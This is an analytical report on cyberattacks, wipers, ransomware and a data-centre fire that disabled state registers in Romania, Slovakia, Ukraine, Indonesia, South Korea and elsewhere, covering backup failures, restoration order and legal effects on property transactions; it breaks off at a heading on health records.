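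In late May 2026 FrostyNeighbor, a group that ESET links to Belarus, wiped data at a Ukrainian manufacturer important to the transport sector. ESET believes this is the first documented destructive attack by a Belarusian group. Antipov (2026) reports in *Белорусские хакеры перешли от шпионажа к уничтожению данных* that the attackers distributed the wiper through group policy, the Windows feature that administrators use to apply settings across a network. The scale of the damage is not public.

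Much less is known about some other recent incidents. In March 2026 the Iran-linked group Handala claimed to have wiped more than 200,000 devices at Stryker, a maker of medical technology, according to SecurityWeek. A month later, the UAE Cyber Security Council warned in *Wiper Malware Campaign Targeting Multiple Sectors* (2026) of a campaign across the region that had already hit some organisations, which it did not name.

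### An ordinary Windows tool at Romania's water authority

Romania's national water authority lost the use of many of its computers in December 2025, about seven months before the attack on the land registry. DNSC (2025) learned of the water authority attack on 20 December. The attackers compromised about 1,000 systems, including database, mapping and email servers and Windows workstations, at the authority and 10 of the country's 11 river-basin administrations.

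They locked the files with BitLocker, an encryption tool that is part of Windows. It normally protects the data on a stolen computer. The owner unlocks the disk with a password or a recovery key, but an intruder with administrator rights can turn BitLocker on and keep the password or key. Antivirus software is unlikely to block it, because it is a genuine Microsoft program working as designed. Defenders would need to notice many machines starting to encrypt their disks at once, or restrict who can turn the tool on.

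An organisation can set Windows to save recovery keys centrally, and a saved key may unlock a disk if the intruder has not replaced it. DNSC did not report whether the water authority had such keys, or how many of the 1,000 compromised systems BitLocker had locked.

The dams kept working because staff operated them on site and took instructions by voice. The attackers left a ransom note demanding contact within seven days, and DNSC repeated its advice not to negotiate. DNSC also disclosed that the domestic intelligence service's protection system for critical state networks did not cover the authority, and that work had begun to add it. The attackers were still unknown when TechRadar published *Ransomware attack on Romanian water agency hits over a thousand systems*.

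### Claims to have destroyed Russian state registers

Ukraine's supporters say they have attacked Russia in the same way that Russian groups have attacked Ukraine. The best-supported claim is from BO Team, a pro-Ukrainian group that claimed responsibility for the 7 October 2024 attack on Pravosudie, Russia's national system for court filings and case records. According to The Record's *Attack claimed by pro-Ukraine hackers*, the group had worked with Ukrainian military intelligence before, but Ukrainian authorities have not publicly confirmed a role in this attack.

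Russia's Audit Chamber, which checks state spending, later found that the attack had deleted about a third of the archive of court cases. Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukrainian hacker attack on Russian judicial system in 2024* puts the loss at 89 million records, which implies an archive of about 270 million. The auditors also found that the websites' external security had last been checked in 2015. A March 2026 report for the Communist group in Russia's parliament, ЦИПКР's *О системных сбоях в сфере информбезопасности*, named the system's collapse in its title as an example of systemic failure.

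Outsiders could confirm the outage because court websites and email were down for a month. They could not count the missing records, and the press reports of the loss all rely on the one audit. The audit is more credible than a hacker's boast because a Russian state body had little to gain from exaggerating a Ukrainian success, although auditors who want to expose neglect have some reason to stress the damage. Individual courts may still hold their own files, from which the state could rebuild some of the archive at great expense.

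There is much less evidence for other claims. In December 2023 Ukraine's military intelligence service announced that it had destroyed the databases and backups of Russia's tax service, but outsiders could not verify this. In January 2025 a group of unknown allegiance claimed to have breached Rosreestr, the agency that keeps Russia's property and land records. The Record reported that Rosreestr denied a breach but confirmed an investigation into the claim. Even a confirmed breach would not show that the hackers had destroyed anything.

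Hackers have reason to exaggerate the damage to gain fame, and the state has reason to understate it so that citizens keep trusting the register. A long outage is some evidence of damage, but staff may also have shut down a healthy system as a precaution.

### Why the attacker's motive matters

A criminal who encrypts a register wants payment, and victims pay only if they expect a working decryption key. A state at war may instead want to destroy the register permanently. If a registry could tell which attacker it faced, it would know whether it might still get its data back from the attacker.

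The cases fit this distinction poorly. WhisperGate is consistent with a state that wants destruction, but it came with a ransom note. ASIS International's *US Charges 5 GRU Officers 1 Civilian With Conspiracy* quotes a US official who described the note as a way to make the attackers look like criminals. The encryptor used in Albania locked each encryption key with a public key and put the result in the ransom note, so whoever held the matching private key could have restored the files. The state hackers who used it had no evident interest in money, yet they used reversible encryption and then wiped disks.

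Criminals can also destroy data that they mean to hold for ransom. According to The Hacker News, the operators of the VECT ransomware have no decrypter to give victims who pay. The attacker who deleted servers at Romania's land registry apparently also wanted money.

An extortionist who still has a stolen copy to sell loses little by deleting the original, and the deletion adds to the pressure on the victim. Attackers may also delete data out of anger or by mistake. Spies can use a wiper to hide their activity. ESET could not tell whether FrostyNeighbor wanted to harm the Ukrainian manufacturer or to erase traces of earlier espionage.

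Some attacks serve more than one motive. In June 2025, US agencies including CISA warned that Iranian-affiliated hackers had worked directly with ransomware criminals to encrypt victims' systems and leak their data. The criminals could profit from such an attack while the state got the disruption it wanted.

Attribution also comes too late to guide the first decisions. Albania named Iran 54 days after the attack. The United States and its allies blamed Russia's military for WhisperGate about four months after it struck, and criminal charges followed in 2024. A registry has to decide within days whether to negotiate or rebuild. It should assume it will not get a decryption key and start rebuilding from its backups, while keeping the encrypted disks in case someone finds a key or a flaw in the encryption.

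Knowing who the attacker was is more useful after the attack, when the registry has to judge whether another is likely. Three days after Albania cut diplomatic ties with Iran, the group behind the July attack struck a restricted government database. The FBI and CISA judged that the September attacks were probably retaliation for the public accusation against Iran and the cutting of ties, and found that the hackers had used methods and software similar to those used in July.

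## Why backups fail

A registry that cannot count on a decryption key depends on its backups, so intruders try to remove them. In June 2025 a specialist from Slovakia's National Security Authority (NBÚ) told a conference that ransomware attackers usually switch off monitoring, copy the data, destroy the backups and only then encrypt. The slides, NBÚ's *Čo prináša nová vyhláška o bezpečnostných opatreniach* (2025), also cite a Sophos survey in which 94% of victims said the attackers had targeted their backups, and the attackers succeeded in 57% of cases. Sophos sells protection against such attacks, but the figures fit events in Romania, where the intruder deleted backup files before anyone noticed the break-in.

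Many backups fail even when no intruder has tampered with them. Most of the data in an Indonesian government data centre had no backup when ransomware struck in 2024, and a fire in South Korea in 2025 destroyed the only copy of 858 terabytes of officials' files.

### What can be wrong with a backup

Sometimes the data was never backed up. Indonesian agencies could choose whether to have a backup, and most did not have one. In South Korea, officials excluded one very large file store from routine backups.

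A backup can also share a weakness with the original. One administrator password may open both, as at Romania's land registry, or a fire may burn the building that holds both. Of the 647 systems South Korean officials first counted at the state data centre in Daejeon, only 352 had a backup at another site, according to The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025).

A backup that survives an attack may be too old. Slovakia's cadastre office lost its systems on a Sunday, and its newest copies dated from the previous Friday. A two-day gap is small for an office that closes at weekends, but a registry could lose thousands of entries if the same gap fell in midweek.

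A recent backup of a whole server may include remote-control programs or extra accounts that an intruder has added, and restoring the server restores those too. In Albania, intruders were inside the government's network for 14 months, so any server backup from that period was suspect. NBÚ's specialist warned that recovery cannot simply return an organisation to its original state. The victim has to build new infrastructure, then transfer the data in a controlled way and check its integrity.

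Restoring only the data is safer than restoring whole servers, but it takes longer because staff must also rebuild the rest of the system. They need machines to run the database, the registry's application, the settings that connect the two, and a list of what they had before. If the backup is encrypted, they also need the key, which is lost if the only copy was on a server the intruder has locked. South Korea had copies of nearly all the systems that burned in Daejeon but still needed months to restore them.

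Staff can find most of these faults in advance by restoring a backup and trying to work with it. Few organisations like to do so, because a realistic test interrupts the service. But Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, a state company, cuts the power to its headquarters without warning to practise switching to its recovery centre. A company representative told a government task force that such drills depend on the will of whoever runs the organisation, according to the National AI Strategy Committee's *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), South Korea's official diagnosis of the Daejeon fire. It is unclear how often the Daejeon centre had practised a full restoration. Its 2025 manual had no target times for recovery, so staff had no standard for judging a test.

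### Indonesia's temporary data centre, June 2024

While Indonesia was building a national data centre for all government institutions, it used three temporary ones, in Surabaya, South Tangerang and Batam. On 20 June 2024, ransomware called Brain Cipher disabled the Surabaya centre. Stratsea's *Indonesia's Cybersecurity Disaster* dates the first detection to 17 June. The attackers demanded 131 billion rupiah, about $8 million, and the government refused to pay, according to TechRadar's *Indonesia president orders audit of government data centers*.

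The attack hit more than 200 institutions. It disrupted services including immigration, visas and passports, and travellers queued at airports, according to Security Management's *Indonesia Refuses to Pay $8M Ransom in Data Center Cyberattack*. The attack disrupted 282 public services, according to Fulcrum's *Indonesia's National Data Centre Ransomware Attack*, which fits the lower figure because one institution can run several services.

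The head of the national cyber agency, Hinsa Siburian, admitted that 98% of the data in the centre had no backup. Backups were optional for agencies, and most lacked the budget for them, according to TechNadu's *Indonesian Government Data Centers Hit by Recent LockBit Hack Didn't Have Backup*. An agency without backups saved money every year and, until June 2024, had no obvious reason to regret the decision. The harm then fell largely on people who had no say in that decision, such as the travellers at the airports.

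The state already ran the centre in Batam, so a shortage of sites does not explain the missing copies. On 1 July the coordinating minister for security, Hadi Tjahjanto, announced that backup was now "mandatory, no longer optional" for ministries, institutions and regional governments, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's *President Jokowi* (2024). He also said that Batam would serve as the recovery site. Agencies that had skipped backups for lack of money would still need funding to comply.

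Two days later the attackers released the decryption key for free, which no recovery plan could have relied on. Even among organisations that pay, only 63% get all their data back, according to figures that NBÚ presented.

### Slovakia's cadastre office, January 2025

Staff at Slovakia's Office of Geodesy, Cartography and Cadastre discovered a ransomware attack at 08:50 on Sunday 5 January 2025. The attackers had encrypted 800 virtual machines and taken down nearly all of the office's working systems, according to *Mesačná správa január 2025* (2025), the monthly report of the government's incident response unit, CSIRT.SK. The office cut its branches off from the network, disconnected from the internet and began checking which backups it could still use.

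The Interior Ministry, which runs the local cadastral departments, at first described the attack as a minor outage. On 6 January the news site Finsider reported an attack, and an employee said managers had forbidden staff to turn on their computers. The ministry confirmed the attack on 8 January. By then, according to Property Forum's *Slovak real estate cadastre malfunctions after cyber attack* (2025), banks could not pay out some approved mortgages, and surveyors had lost the corrections that make satellite positioning precise enough for their work, because the cadastre's systems also supplied those.

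Early reports put the ransom demand at a seven-figure sum in dollars, but opposition MPs later said it was €12 million. The state did not pay.

Accounts of the Slovak land registry's backups conflict. The technology site Živé.sk reported that the office lacked comprehensive backups from which it could recover quickly. CIJ Europe's *Hackers target Slovak Land Registry in major cyberattack, data recovery uncertain* added that the office had reportedly not made regular automatic backups. The agriculture minister, Richard Takáč, said that all the data was backed up and that nobody would lose their property.

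On 14 January the heads of the cadastre office and NBÚ met opposition MPs. One of the MPs, Ján Horecký, said afterwards that the office had four backups and the attackers had compromised only one, according to *Opposition*, a report by the Slovak news agency TASR. Another MP, Ján Hargaš, told the agency that the newest copies dated from 3 January and might be incomplete.

The office supplied the count of four and had an interest in sounding prepared. But the MPs were its critics, and one of their allies was demanding the chairman's resignation, so they had little reason to pass on good news they doubted. Both accounts can be true, since the office may have had several copies of the ownership data but no copy of the complete system that would have let it restart within days.

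The pace of the recovery supports that reading. On 14 January neither the office nor NBÚ could say when the data would be back. Local branches began to reopen that week, but each could serve only its own district, and the central system still had no restart date, according to Ekonomika DNES's *Real estate ownership data safe despite cyber-attack on cadaster* (2025). About a week later the office put up a temporary website with the cadastre's data as of 3 January, according to Hill's *Slovak cadastral office launches online platform*. Some of the office's services were still down at that point, and the disruption lasted several weeks in all.

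Horecký thought that comparing the databases would guarantee a correct result. A comparison would show where the copies differed, including anything the attackers had changed in the compromised one, but it would not reveal a false entry that predated all four copies.

On 10 January, Takáč also said there were "strong indications and suspicions" that the attack had probably come from Ukraine, according to TASR's *Takac*. The only reason he gave was a similar attack in Russia on 8 and 9 January. Slovakia and Ukraine were in a dispute at the time because Ukraine had stopped the transit of Russian gas on 1 January. Pavlina Pavlova, a Slovak cyber policy expert, told Infosecurity Magazine that members of the government, including the prime minister, were treating a Ukrainian link as a leading line of investigation but had not disclosed any details about the attackers (*Slovakia Hit by Historic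 Cyber-Attack on Land Registry*).

Takáč did not name the Russian victim. He may have meant Nodex, an internet provider that confirmed on 8 January that an attack had destroyed its network. The Ukrainian Cyber Alliance, a hacker group, claimed the attack and boasted of wiping the company's data. CERT-EU's *Cyber Brief (January 2025)* (2025) lists both incidents but does not link them. Takáč may instead have meant the claimed breach of Rosreestr, which the agency denied.

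Neither case is good evidence. Ransomware is so common that two attacks in the same week prove little. The attackers also behaved differently, since those in Slovakia asked for millions while those at Nodex advertised the destruction. A ransom demand can be a disguise, as it was in Ukraine in 2022, so it does not rule out a state or its supporters. But an accusation requires evidence connecting the two attacks, such as shared software or servers, and Takáč offered none.

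Ukraine's embassy replied on 28 January that the public evidence was not enough to identify the source, according to TASR's *Ukraine Takes Objection to Accusations of Cadastre Cyber Attack* (2025). The embassy was right, but its suggestion that Russian secret services support many ransomware criminals is not evidence about this attack either. CSIRT.SK's report for January listed both the attacker and the method of entry as unknown. The investigation was still open later in 2025, when the office's head of IT expected a new system to take at least two years, according to Galjuš in *After Hacker Attack, Land Registry to Be Protected by Same Company*.

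Not knowing how the intruder got in also complicated the recovery. Nobody can be sure which backups predate an intrusion until investigators know when and how the intruder entered.

### The fire in Daejeon, September 2025

South Korea's National Information Resources Service runs the government's main data centres. On 26 September 2025 a fire broke out at its Daejeon centre while workers were moving lithium-ion batteries out of a fifth-floor server room. The service had ordered the move as a precaution after a fire at a private data centre in 2022. The contractors had not fully cut the power to the battery racks, and state auditors think sparks between two racks started the fire. Five months earlier an official had turned away fire inspectors because the server rooms were a security zone, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center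 fire* (2026).

The fire burned until the following evening and destroyed one server room with 96 systems. Staff shut down the rest of the centre to protect it. The government first counted 647 affected systems. It corrected the number to 709 on 9 October, after technicians restored the internal management system, N-TOPS, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709*. Until then, recovery managers had worked for almost two weeks without an accurate list of the affected systems.

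| Date | Days after the fire | Systems working |
|---|---|---|
| 2 October | 6 | 110 of 647 (the first count) |
| 9 October | 13 | 193 of 709 |
| 31 October | 35 | 631 of 709 |
| 14 November | 49 | 693 of 709 |
| 30 December | 95 | All 709 |

On 9 October about 400 systems that had not burned were still off because the fire or the shutdown had disabled the power, cooling and network equipment they needed. In a neighbouring server room, technicians had to remove dust before they could restore power.

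Of the 96 systems that burned, 95 had backups, according to TechRadar's *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way*. None had a standby server elsewhere that could take over. The National AI Strategy Committee distinguishes a backup, which preserves data, from a disaster recovery system, which keeps a system running or restarts it quickly. An official of the service told the committee's task force that staff had to restore much of the data by hand and wait for new machines. The cabinet approved 130.3 billion won for computing equipment on 21 October, 25 days after the fire. One agency with a top-grade system had asked for a standby in March 2024, but the service refused to provide one until it had settled its policy on standbys.

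The order of the work also slowed recovery. Staff began with the worst-damaged rooms instead of the most important systems, because their manual set no priorities or target times. Of the 58 systems that most needed a fast recovery, 12 were down for more than three weeks, according to Financial News' *BAI* (2026), an account of the state audit. A study for the auditors put the total damage at 351.1 billion won, almost six times the service's own estimate of 59.7 billion.

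G-Drive, where officials kept their working files, was the only burned system without a backup. It held 858 terabytes for 125,000 active users. The Interior Ministry said G-Drive was left out of the backup routine because it was "large-capacity, low-performance storage", according to The Asia Business Daily's *We Will Accelerate Recovery*. The explanation is weak because the total comes to less than 7 gigabytes per user, which fits on a cheap memory stick. After a slow first copy, the service would have needed to copy only new and changed files.

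Documents that officials had sent for approval were also stored in another system, so the ministry believed that final reports had survived, but drafts, notes and supporting data were lost. The Ministry of Personnel Management suffered most because its staff reportedly kept all their work on G-Drive. A registry could have a similar gap if it backs up its database well but keeps the scanned deeds and correspondence behind the entries in cheaper storage with no backups.

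### What a fire can show about a wiper

Fires and wiper malware both destroy data that no decryption key can restore, and both can stop hundreds of services at once. The victim then has to rebuild from whatever copies exist. The Daejeon fire is good evidence about rebuilding because it is unusually well documented. South Korea published running totals of the systems restored, and its auditors later examined the delays, whereas a government under attack may hide its losses or not know them.

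A registry with clean backups could recover faster from a wiper attack than from a fire, because the building and most of the hardware would still work. Much of the delay after the Daejeon fire came from dust, damaged cooling and the purchase of new machines. After a wiper attack, the registry may still have to set some machines aside as evidence and check the rest before using them again.

However, the fire at the Daejeon centre could not reach the copies kept at its site in Gongju, whereas an intruder with the right password could have reached them if they were online. An intruder can also choose the most important systems, steal data before destroying it and return after the recovery, as the attackers did in Albania. Staff in Daejeon could trust the last backup made before the fire, but after an attack even that backup may be compromised, because the intruder may have been inside the network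 for months.

The service said it backed up more than 60% of its major systems' data online every day and offline at the end of each month. After the fire, staff could use a daily copy. If an intruder had erased the online copies that same day, the newest offline copies would have been 26 days old, from the end of August. A register that takes 5,000 entries a day would then have lost 130,000 entries instead of 5,000 at most.

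## Restoring registers and the transactions made during an outage

Ukraine took 32 days to restore its Justice Ministry's registers after an attack on 19 December 2024, although it had backups. Officials then had to enter the births, marriages, deaths and inheritances that had occurred during the outage. If two people claim the same house, the order of these late entries can decide who owns it.

### The attack on Ukraine's Justice Ministry

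The ministry manages about 60 state databases, according to The Record's *Ukraine restores state registers after suspected Russian cyberattack*. They include registers of births, marriages and deaths, companies, notarial documents and property rights. By 20 December, more than 20 services in Diia, the state's app for citizens, were also unavailable, according to dev.ua's *The Ministry of Justice confirmed that the cyberattack on state registers*. The ministry had at first reported a network infrastructure failure, while hackers were already boasting on Telegram. Justice minister Olha Stefanishyna confirmed an attack late on 19 December, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russian Hackers Launch Large Cyberattack on Ukraine's State Registries*.

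The attackers had prepared for several months, but the Security Service of Ukraine (SSU) would not disclose how (Volokita and Tunik-Fryz, 2024, *Largest cyberattack on Ukraine's state registers was months in the making*). Long preparation fits what Oleksandr Potii, the head of Ukraine's communications security agency, saw elsewhere in 2024. He told Estonia's cybersecurity authority, RIA, that Russian hackers were trying to stay undetected for as long as possible (RIA, *SSSCIP chief*).

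The Security Service of Ukraine (SSU) blamed a hacker group affiliated with the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Its text *SSU Cyber Security Department* treats the group's involvement as established, but Volodymyr Karastelyov, the department's acting head, called it only "the main line of enquiry". His cautious wording is probably closer to what investigators knew so soon after the attack. Investigators opened a case under the article of the criminal code on violations of the laws and customs of war.

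When the registers reopened, The Record noted that officials had published no detailed analysis of the attack. Stefanishyna later told a forum that investigators knew how the attack had been possible, who on the Russian side had taken part and who in Ukraine would bear responsibility, but she named nobody and gave no detailed analysis.

The hackers said they had got in through National Information Systems (NIS), the state company that operated the registers. A member of parliament said a top-level account had helped them, according to The Kyiv Independent. The two claims are consistent, since an operator's administrators have such accounts, but neither is proof. The ministry ended its cooperation with NIS and started a criminal investigation into the company. Yet Stefanishyna also insisted that the registers' administrators had not caused the outage. This seems inconsistent with ending the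 cooperation, unless she meant only that the outage was an attack and not an accident.

*Russia's biggest cyber attack on Ukraine* (Romanenko, 2024) reports that the hackers claimed to have destroyed all the data they reached, including backup copies on servers in Poland. UNITED24 Media reported their claim to have stolen and deleted more than a billion rows. The ministry replied that it had backups and had lost nothing.

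Every major register was restored, so the claim that the backups were destroyed cannot be true of all of them. The hackers may still have destroyed the live databases. The ministry had to rebuild its platforms and fill them from backups, which it probably would not have done if the originals had been usable.

When a system is restored from backups, the claim that nothing was lost is true only if the newest backup was made just before the attack, or if staff recovered the missing entries from notaries and paper files. In its statements, the ministry did not give the age of its backups, so Baker McKenzie had good reason to tell property owners to check their entries.

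### Why the notaries' registers came back first

Stefanishyna at first named the civil status, company and property registers as the priorities, according to UNITED24 Media. By 23 December the ministry planned to restore three registers used by notaries first and the property register last, according to its first deputy minister, Mykola Kucheriavenko.

| Register | Back in service | Days after the attack | What people could do again |
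|---|---|---|---|
| Powers of attorney, special notarial forms, inheritance | 30 December | 11 | Register powers of attorney, wills and inheritance cases, and check that a form is genuine |
| Civil status | 4 January | 16 | Register births, marriages and other events electronically |
| Companies, sole traders and public organisations | 9 January | 21 | Search the register and order extracts |
| Property rights and other remaining registers | 20 January | 32 | Resume property business, once notaries regained access |

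Romanenko attributes the order of restoration to logistics, without further explanation. A likely reason is that other transactions depend on the notarial registers. If a daughter sells property on her father's behalf, the notary has to check that her power of attorney is still valid, so a working property register alone would not have been enough. The notarial registers are also easier to reopen under new security rules because only a limited group of professionals uses them.

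Civil registrars could record births and deaths on paper, so restoring their register was less urgent. The property register was restored last, even though property sales, gifts and mortgages had stopped altogether. The ministry may have wanted the most time to check the register in which a wrong entry would do the most harm. The delay harmed people who had sold one home to buy another.

On 22 December the ministry expected full restoration in about two weeks, according to The Kyiv Independent, which would have meant around 5 January. That estimate was too optimistic. The ministry later predicted the end of January and finished before then.

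### From isolation to re-entry

Staff first have to stop the damage from spreading by cutting the affected machines off from the internet and from each other, as Slovakia's cadastre office did. They also keep the disks and logs as evidence.

Staff then look for a clean copy. A backup of a whole server can contain the attackers' tools, so staff can reinstall the operating system and the registry's application from the makers' original files and take only the entries, scanned documents and settings from the backup. Kucheriavenko described a similar sequence, in which the new platforms were in place on 23 December and the backups were due to be validated the next day, before staff started to load the data.

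The registry should rebuild its login system before it connects the restored data to anything, since the old accounts may include the intruder's. A land registry has outside users as well as staff, so it may have to issue new credentials to thousands of notaries, surveyors and bank employees and make sure each set reaches the right person. Email is a poor way to send them just after an attack, because the intruder may be reading it.

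After loading the data, staff check it. Sequence numbers are a simple way to find losses. Suppose the last application in the restored copy is number 48,210, and a notary holds a receipt for number 48,933 from the morning of the attack. If the registry numbers applications without gaps, 723 are missing, and staff can ask the notaries for those. Staff also look for contradictions, such as a mortgage on a plot that does not exist or a sale by someone who never owned the house. These checks don't detect a consistent forgery, so staff also need to compare a sample of entries with the deeds.

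Officials should get access before the public, because they can spot errors while few people are relying on the register. They also need time to enter the backlog before new transactions arrive. When Ukraine's property register resumed on 20 January, notaries and state registrars still had no access while the ministry updated the data. Baker McKenzie expected the update to take a couple more days. Bereziuk reports in *Unified State Register services are back up and running after cyberattack* that the company register's portal regained only read functions on 9 January: searches, extracts, the results of applications and access for government bodies.

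The last step is to enter the transactions made during the outage. The ministry said all notarial acts from the downtime would be in the system within five business days, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine's Justice Ministry restores first three registers after Russian cyberattack*. Enforcement officers, who collect debts under court orders, were still adding their data when Stefanishyna announced the full restoration, according to Ukrinform's *State registers fully restored following cyberattack, Ukrainian data remain intact*.

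When staff enter transactions from an outage into the restored register, they need to record two dates for each, the date of the event and the date of entry. A child born on 22 December is entitled to benefits from that day even if the registrar enters the birth on 6 January. Some entries also need a check that the official could not make during the outage. For example, a registrar who recorded a marriage on paper may have been unable to check whether either person was already married, and has to do so once the register is back.

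### Two buyers and two banks under Romanian law

In Romania a sale of land is valid only if a notary authenticates it, and the notary must first obtain an extract from the land register. *The cyberattack on ANCPI*, an analysis by Ispas, Ionescu and Bănică of the law firm Filip & Company, explains that people therefore could not complete sales, gifts or mortgages of property during the July 2026 outage. They could still sign leases, powers of attorney and most private promises to sell.

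Suppose Ana promises in writing on 20 July to sell her house to Bogdan and takes a deposit of €10,000. A week later she promises the same house to Carmen and takes a second deposit. Normally Bogdan could have had Ana's promise to him noted in the register, where Carmen's notary would have seen it. While the register is down, Bogdan can't have the promise noted and Carmen's notary can't check for it.

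Neither Bogdan nor Carmen owns the house yet. Once the service returns, the first notary to obtain an extract for authentication gains an advantage, because under Romania's land registration law the extract blocks other entries on the property for ten working days. If Carmen's notary is first, Ana and Carmen can sign the final contract and Carmen can register it. Under Article 891 of the Romanian Civil Code, when one seller has given two people rights that exclude each other, the first to register counts as the owner, whatever the dates of their contracts. Bogdan would then lose the house even though he signed first. He could demand his money back from Ana, and damages if she still has assets.

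The outcome is harsher if the conflict is between two banks. Suppose Ana mortgaged the house to Bank A on Monday 13 July for a €100,000 loan, and the notary applied for registration that afternoon. The registry stopped working before processing the application. After the restart, she mortgaged the house to Bank B for another €100,000. Under Article 890 of the Civil Code, the order in which the registry recorded the applications determines the rank of the mortgages.

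If the record of Bank A's application survived, Bank A ranks first. If it was on a server that the intruder deleted, Bank B's application may be the earliest in the restored system, and a literal reading of the rule would then put Bank B ahead. If the house later sells for €120,000, the bank ranked first gets its €100,000 back and the other gets €20,000, before costs and interest, so Bank A could lose €80,000 even though it did nothing wrong.

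One question the outage left open, according to Ispas and colleagues, is what happens to deeds that notaries had drawn up but not yet registered. The registry can prevent most disputes over these deeds by entering pre-attack applications before it accepts new ones. The evidence for this should exist, because Romanian notaries keep the paper original of every authentic deed in their own archives and send the land registry only a duplicate. Their files should also show when each application was sent.

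### Missed deadlines and force majeure

The Romanian outage made many contractual deadlines for completing a sale impossible to meet. Force majeure excuses someone who breaks a contract because of an event beyond their control. Article 1351 of the Civil Code requires the event to be external, unforeseeable, absolutely insurmountable and unavoidable.

The law firm Schoenherr thinks the attack meets all four conditions of force majeure for buyers, sellers, developers and banks, though not necessarily for the agency itself. Its lawyers argue in *Romania* (2026) that no private party had any influence over the agency's security, and that the state offers no other way to obtain an extract or register a right. They regard unforeseeability as the weakest point, because attacks on Romanian public institutions are no longer new. That seems right, since a developer who signed a contract in spring 2026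 could have known about Slovakia's outage the year before and the attack on Romania's water authority in December. Schoenherr and Filip & Company both advise the kind of client who benefits from a finding of force majeure, but their lawyers reached similar views independently.

A successful force majeure claim releases a party from damages for being late, but it does not move the deadline. The Civil Code suspends an obligation for a "reasonable period" during a temporary impossibility, and a court may later disagree with the parties about what was reasonable. Schoenherr and Ispas and colleagues therefore both advise signing an addendum with a new date. A party who relies on the outage must also notify the other side within a reasonable time, or it may owe damages for failing to do so.

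If the seller cannot get an extract from the register, the buyer cannot ask a court to complete the purchase instead. A court can do so only when the seller refuses without justification, and being unable to get an extract justifies the refusal.

Deadlines set by public law are harder still to deal with, because no private agreement can extend them. Building permits kept expiring during the outage, and to extend one, an investor needed cadastral documents that nobody could issue. Someone whose permit lapses has to start the procedure again. Wind and solar projects risked losing their reserved grid capacity.

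Schoenherr proposed letting applicants submit the latest extract they had, with a sworn statement that nothing had changed, and supply the missing papers later. Ispas and colleagues report that the state agency that finances rural investment did something similar for its green energy grants. Applicants could enter a zero where the form asked for cadastral data and upload a sworn statement instead of the extract. Accepting sworn statements is cheap and quick, but it depends on the applicant's honesty, so it is better suited to a grant application that officials will check again than to a sale that a later buyer will rely on.

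The land registry agency extended the validity of extracts for authentication and its own processing deadlines for as long as the system was down. Parliament passed Law 161/2026, in force from 7 August, which moved the deadline for buying certain new homes at the reduced 9% VAT rate from 31 July to 30 September. The law covers homes of up to 120 square metres that cost no more than 600,000 lei before tax, so a buyer can save up to 72,000 lei. The new deadline was 50 days after e-Terra's partial restart on 11 August.

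When Schoenherr wrote on 10 August, building permits had no such extension. Its lawyers pointed to the emergency decree of 2020, which automatically extended the validity of official documents during the pandemic. A standing law that did the same whenever a state register fails would be better, because Parliament needed more than three weeks to extend even one deadline. Such a law would need a clear start and end date for each outage, since people could dispute when a register became available again after a staged reopening like Romania's.

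### What fallbacks can replace

During an outage, staff can record new events on paper, but they cannot complete transactions that require checking existing records. When Ukraine's registers were offline in December 2024, registrars could still record births, but notaries could not certify house sales because they could not check who owned the property.

The Circuit Court of Cook County, which includes Chicago, had a milder form of the same problem. On Thanksgiving Day, 26 November 2026, a cyberattack disrupted its case lookup portal and Odyssey, the platform that handles filings and case records. From the following Monday, the court worked only on paper. Greig (2026), in *Government systems in Illinois, Alabama taken down after cybersecurity incidents*, reports that lawyers and litigants had to bring their filings to a courthouse, and that an emergency order allowed the court to accept them.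 Hearings went ahead as scheduled.

Filing works on paper because a clerk can stamp a document with the date, and the parties keep copies of what they submit. But it is slow in a county of 5.1 million people, and every paper filing adds to the work of updating the electronic files later. *'Cybersecurity incident' causes circuit court's paper-only switch* (Henderson, 2026) reported that the clerk's office could not say when electronic filing would return. CBS News' *Cook County courts to restore one of two disabled online platforms* reported that one platform would come back on Saturday 5 December. That day a local site carried Focal News' *Cook County Court Online Records Partially Restored After Cyberattack, E-Filing Still Down* (2026), which reported that people could see some records again.

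During an outage, legal authority to accept paper filings matters as much as the paper forms. Without it, a clerk who accepts a handwritten filing may create a dispute about whether it is valid. Germany's Land Register Code already provides this authority for land. Section 148 lets the head of a land registry order entries in a substitute paper register while the electronic one is down, as long as this is unlikely to cause confusion. The registrar still needs a readable copy of the existing entries to know what the seller can sell. A separate read-only copy of the register that officials could consult during an outage would therefore help house buyers more than paper forms would.

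Czechia's fallbacks worked better because the attack did not reach as far. On the morning of Sunday 29 November 2026, the Digital and Information Agency (DIA) detected an attack on the Citizen Portal, where Czechs use state services online. (*Czechia suspends government portals, digital ID service after cyberattack* (Antoniuk, 2026), published in The Record, gives the day as Saturday.) The agency closed the portal and, as a precaution, also closed an information site and eDoklady, an app that replaces the identity card.

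People could carry their physical identity cards instead of using the app. They could also reach their data boxes (official electronic mailboxes) through a separate website that kept working, as Pospěch explains in *Portál občana stále nefunguje. Po pokusu o útok stát odstavil i eDoklady*. Both alternatives existed before the attack and did not depend on the portal. They could not fully replace it, because the portal also lets people view official records and submit applications in one place.

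The services returned on 1 December. Slížek's *Portál občana i eDoklady jsou opět dostupné, kvůli útoku nefungovaly dva dny* reports that the intruders had entered the system for editing the portal's web pages and changed the header to name a Chinese hacking group, which does not show who they were. The agency's director, Bohdan Urban, told Czech Television that nobody had updated the editorial part since 2023 and that contractors' staff had also made a mistake in managing access, according to Domácí Politika's *Útok na Portál občana umožnila neaktualizovaná část z roku 2023* (2026). Urban said that no personal data had leaked, although the investigation could take tens of weeks.

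On Sunday morning, the agency could not know how far the intruders had got. Closing all three services for a defaced web page may look excessive with hindsight, but two days without a portal do much less harm than four weeks without a land register.

The agency handled communication less well. It put no outage notice on the closed sites because it wanted to preserve evidence. Visitors therefore could not learn there that the separate mailbox site still worked or that they should bring their cards. The agency apologised and promised to inform users on the affected portals next time. Redirecting visitors to a simple page on an unaffected server should make that possible without disturbing the evidence.

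## Attacks on health records

A hospital that shuts off access to its records as a precaution, as Czechia did with its web portal, must still treat patients, and a doctor may need to know within minutes which blood thinner an unconscious patient takes. If the record is missing or wrong, the treatment can cause an injury that correcting the record later does not undo.

### National registers and hospital records

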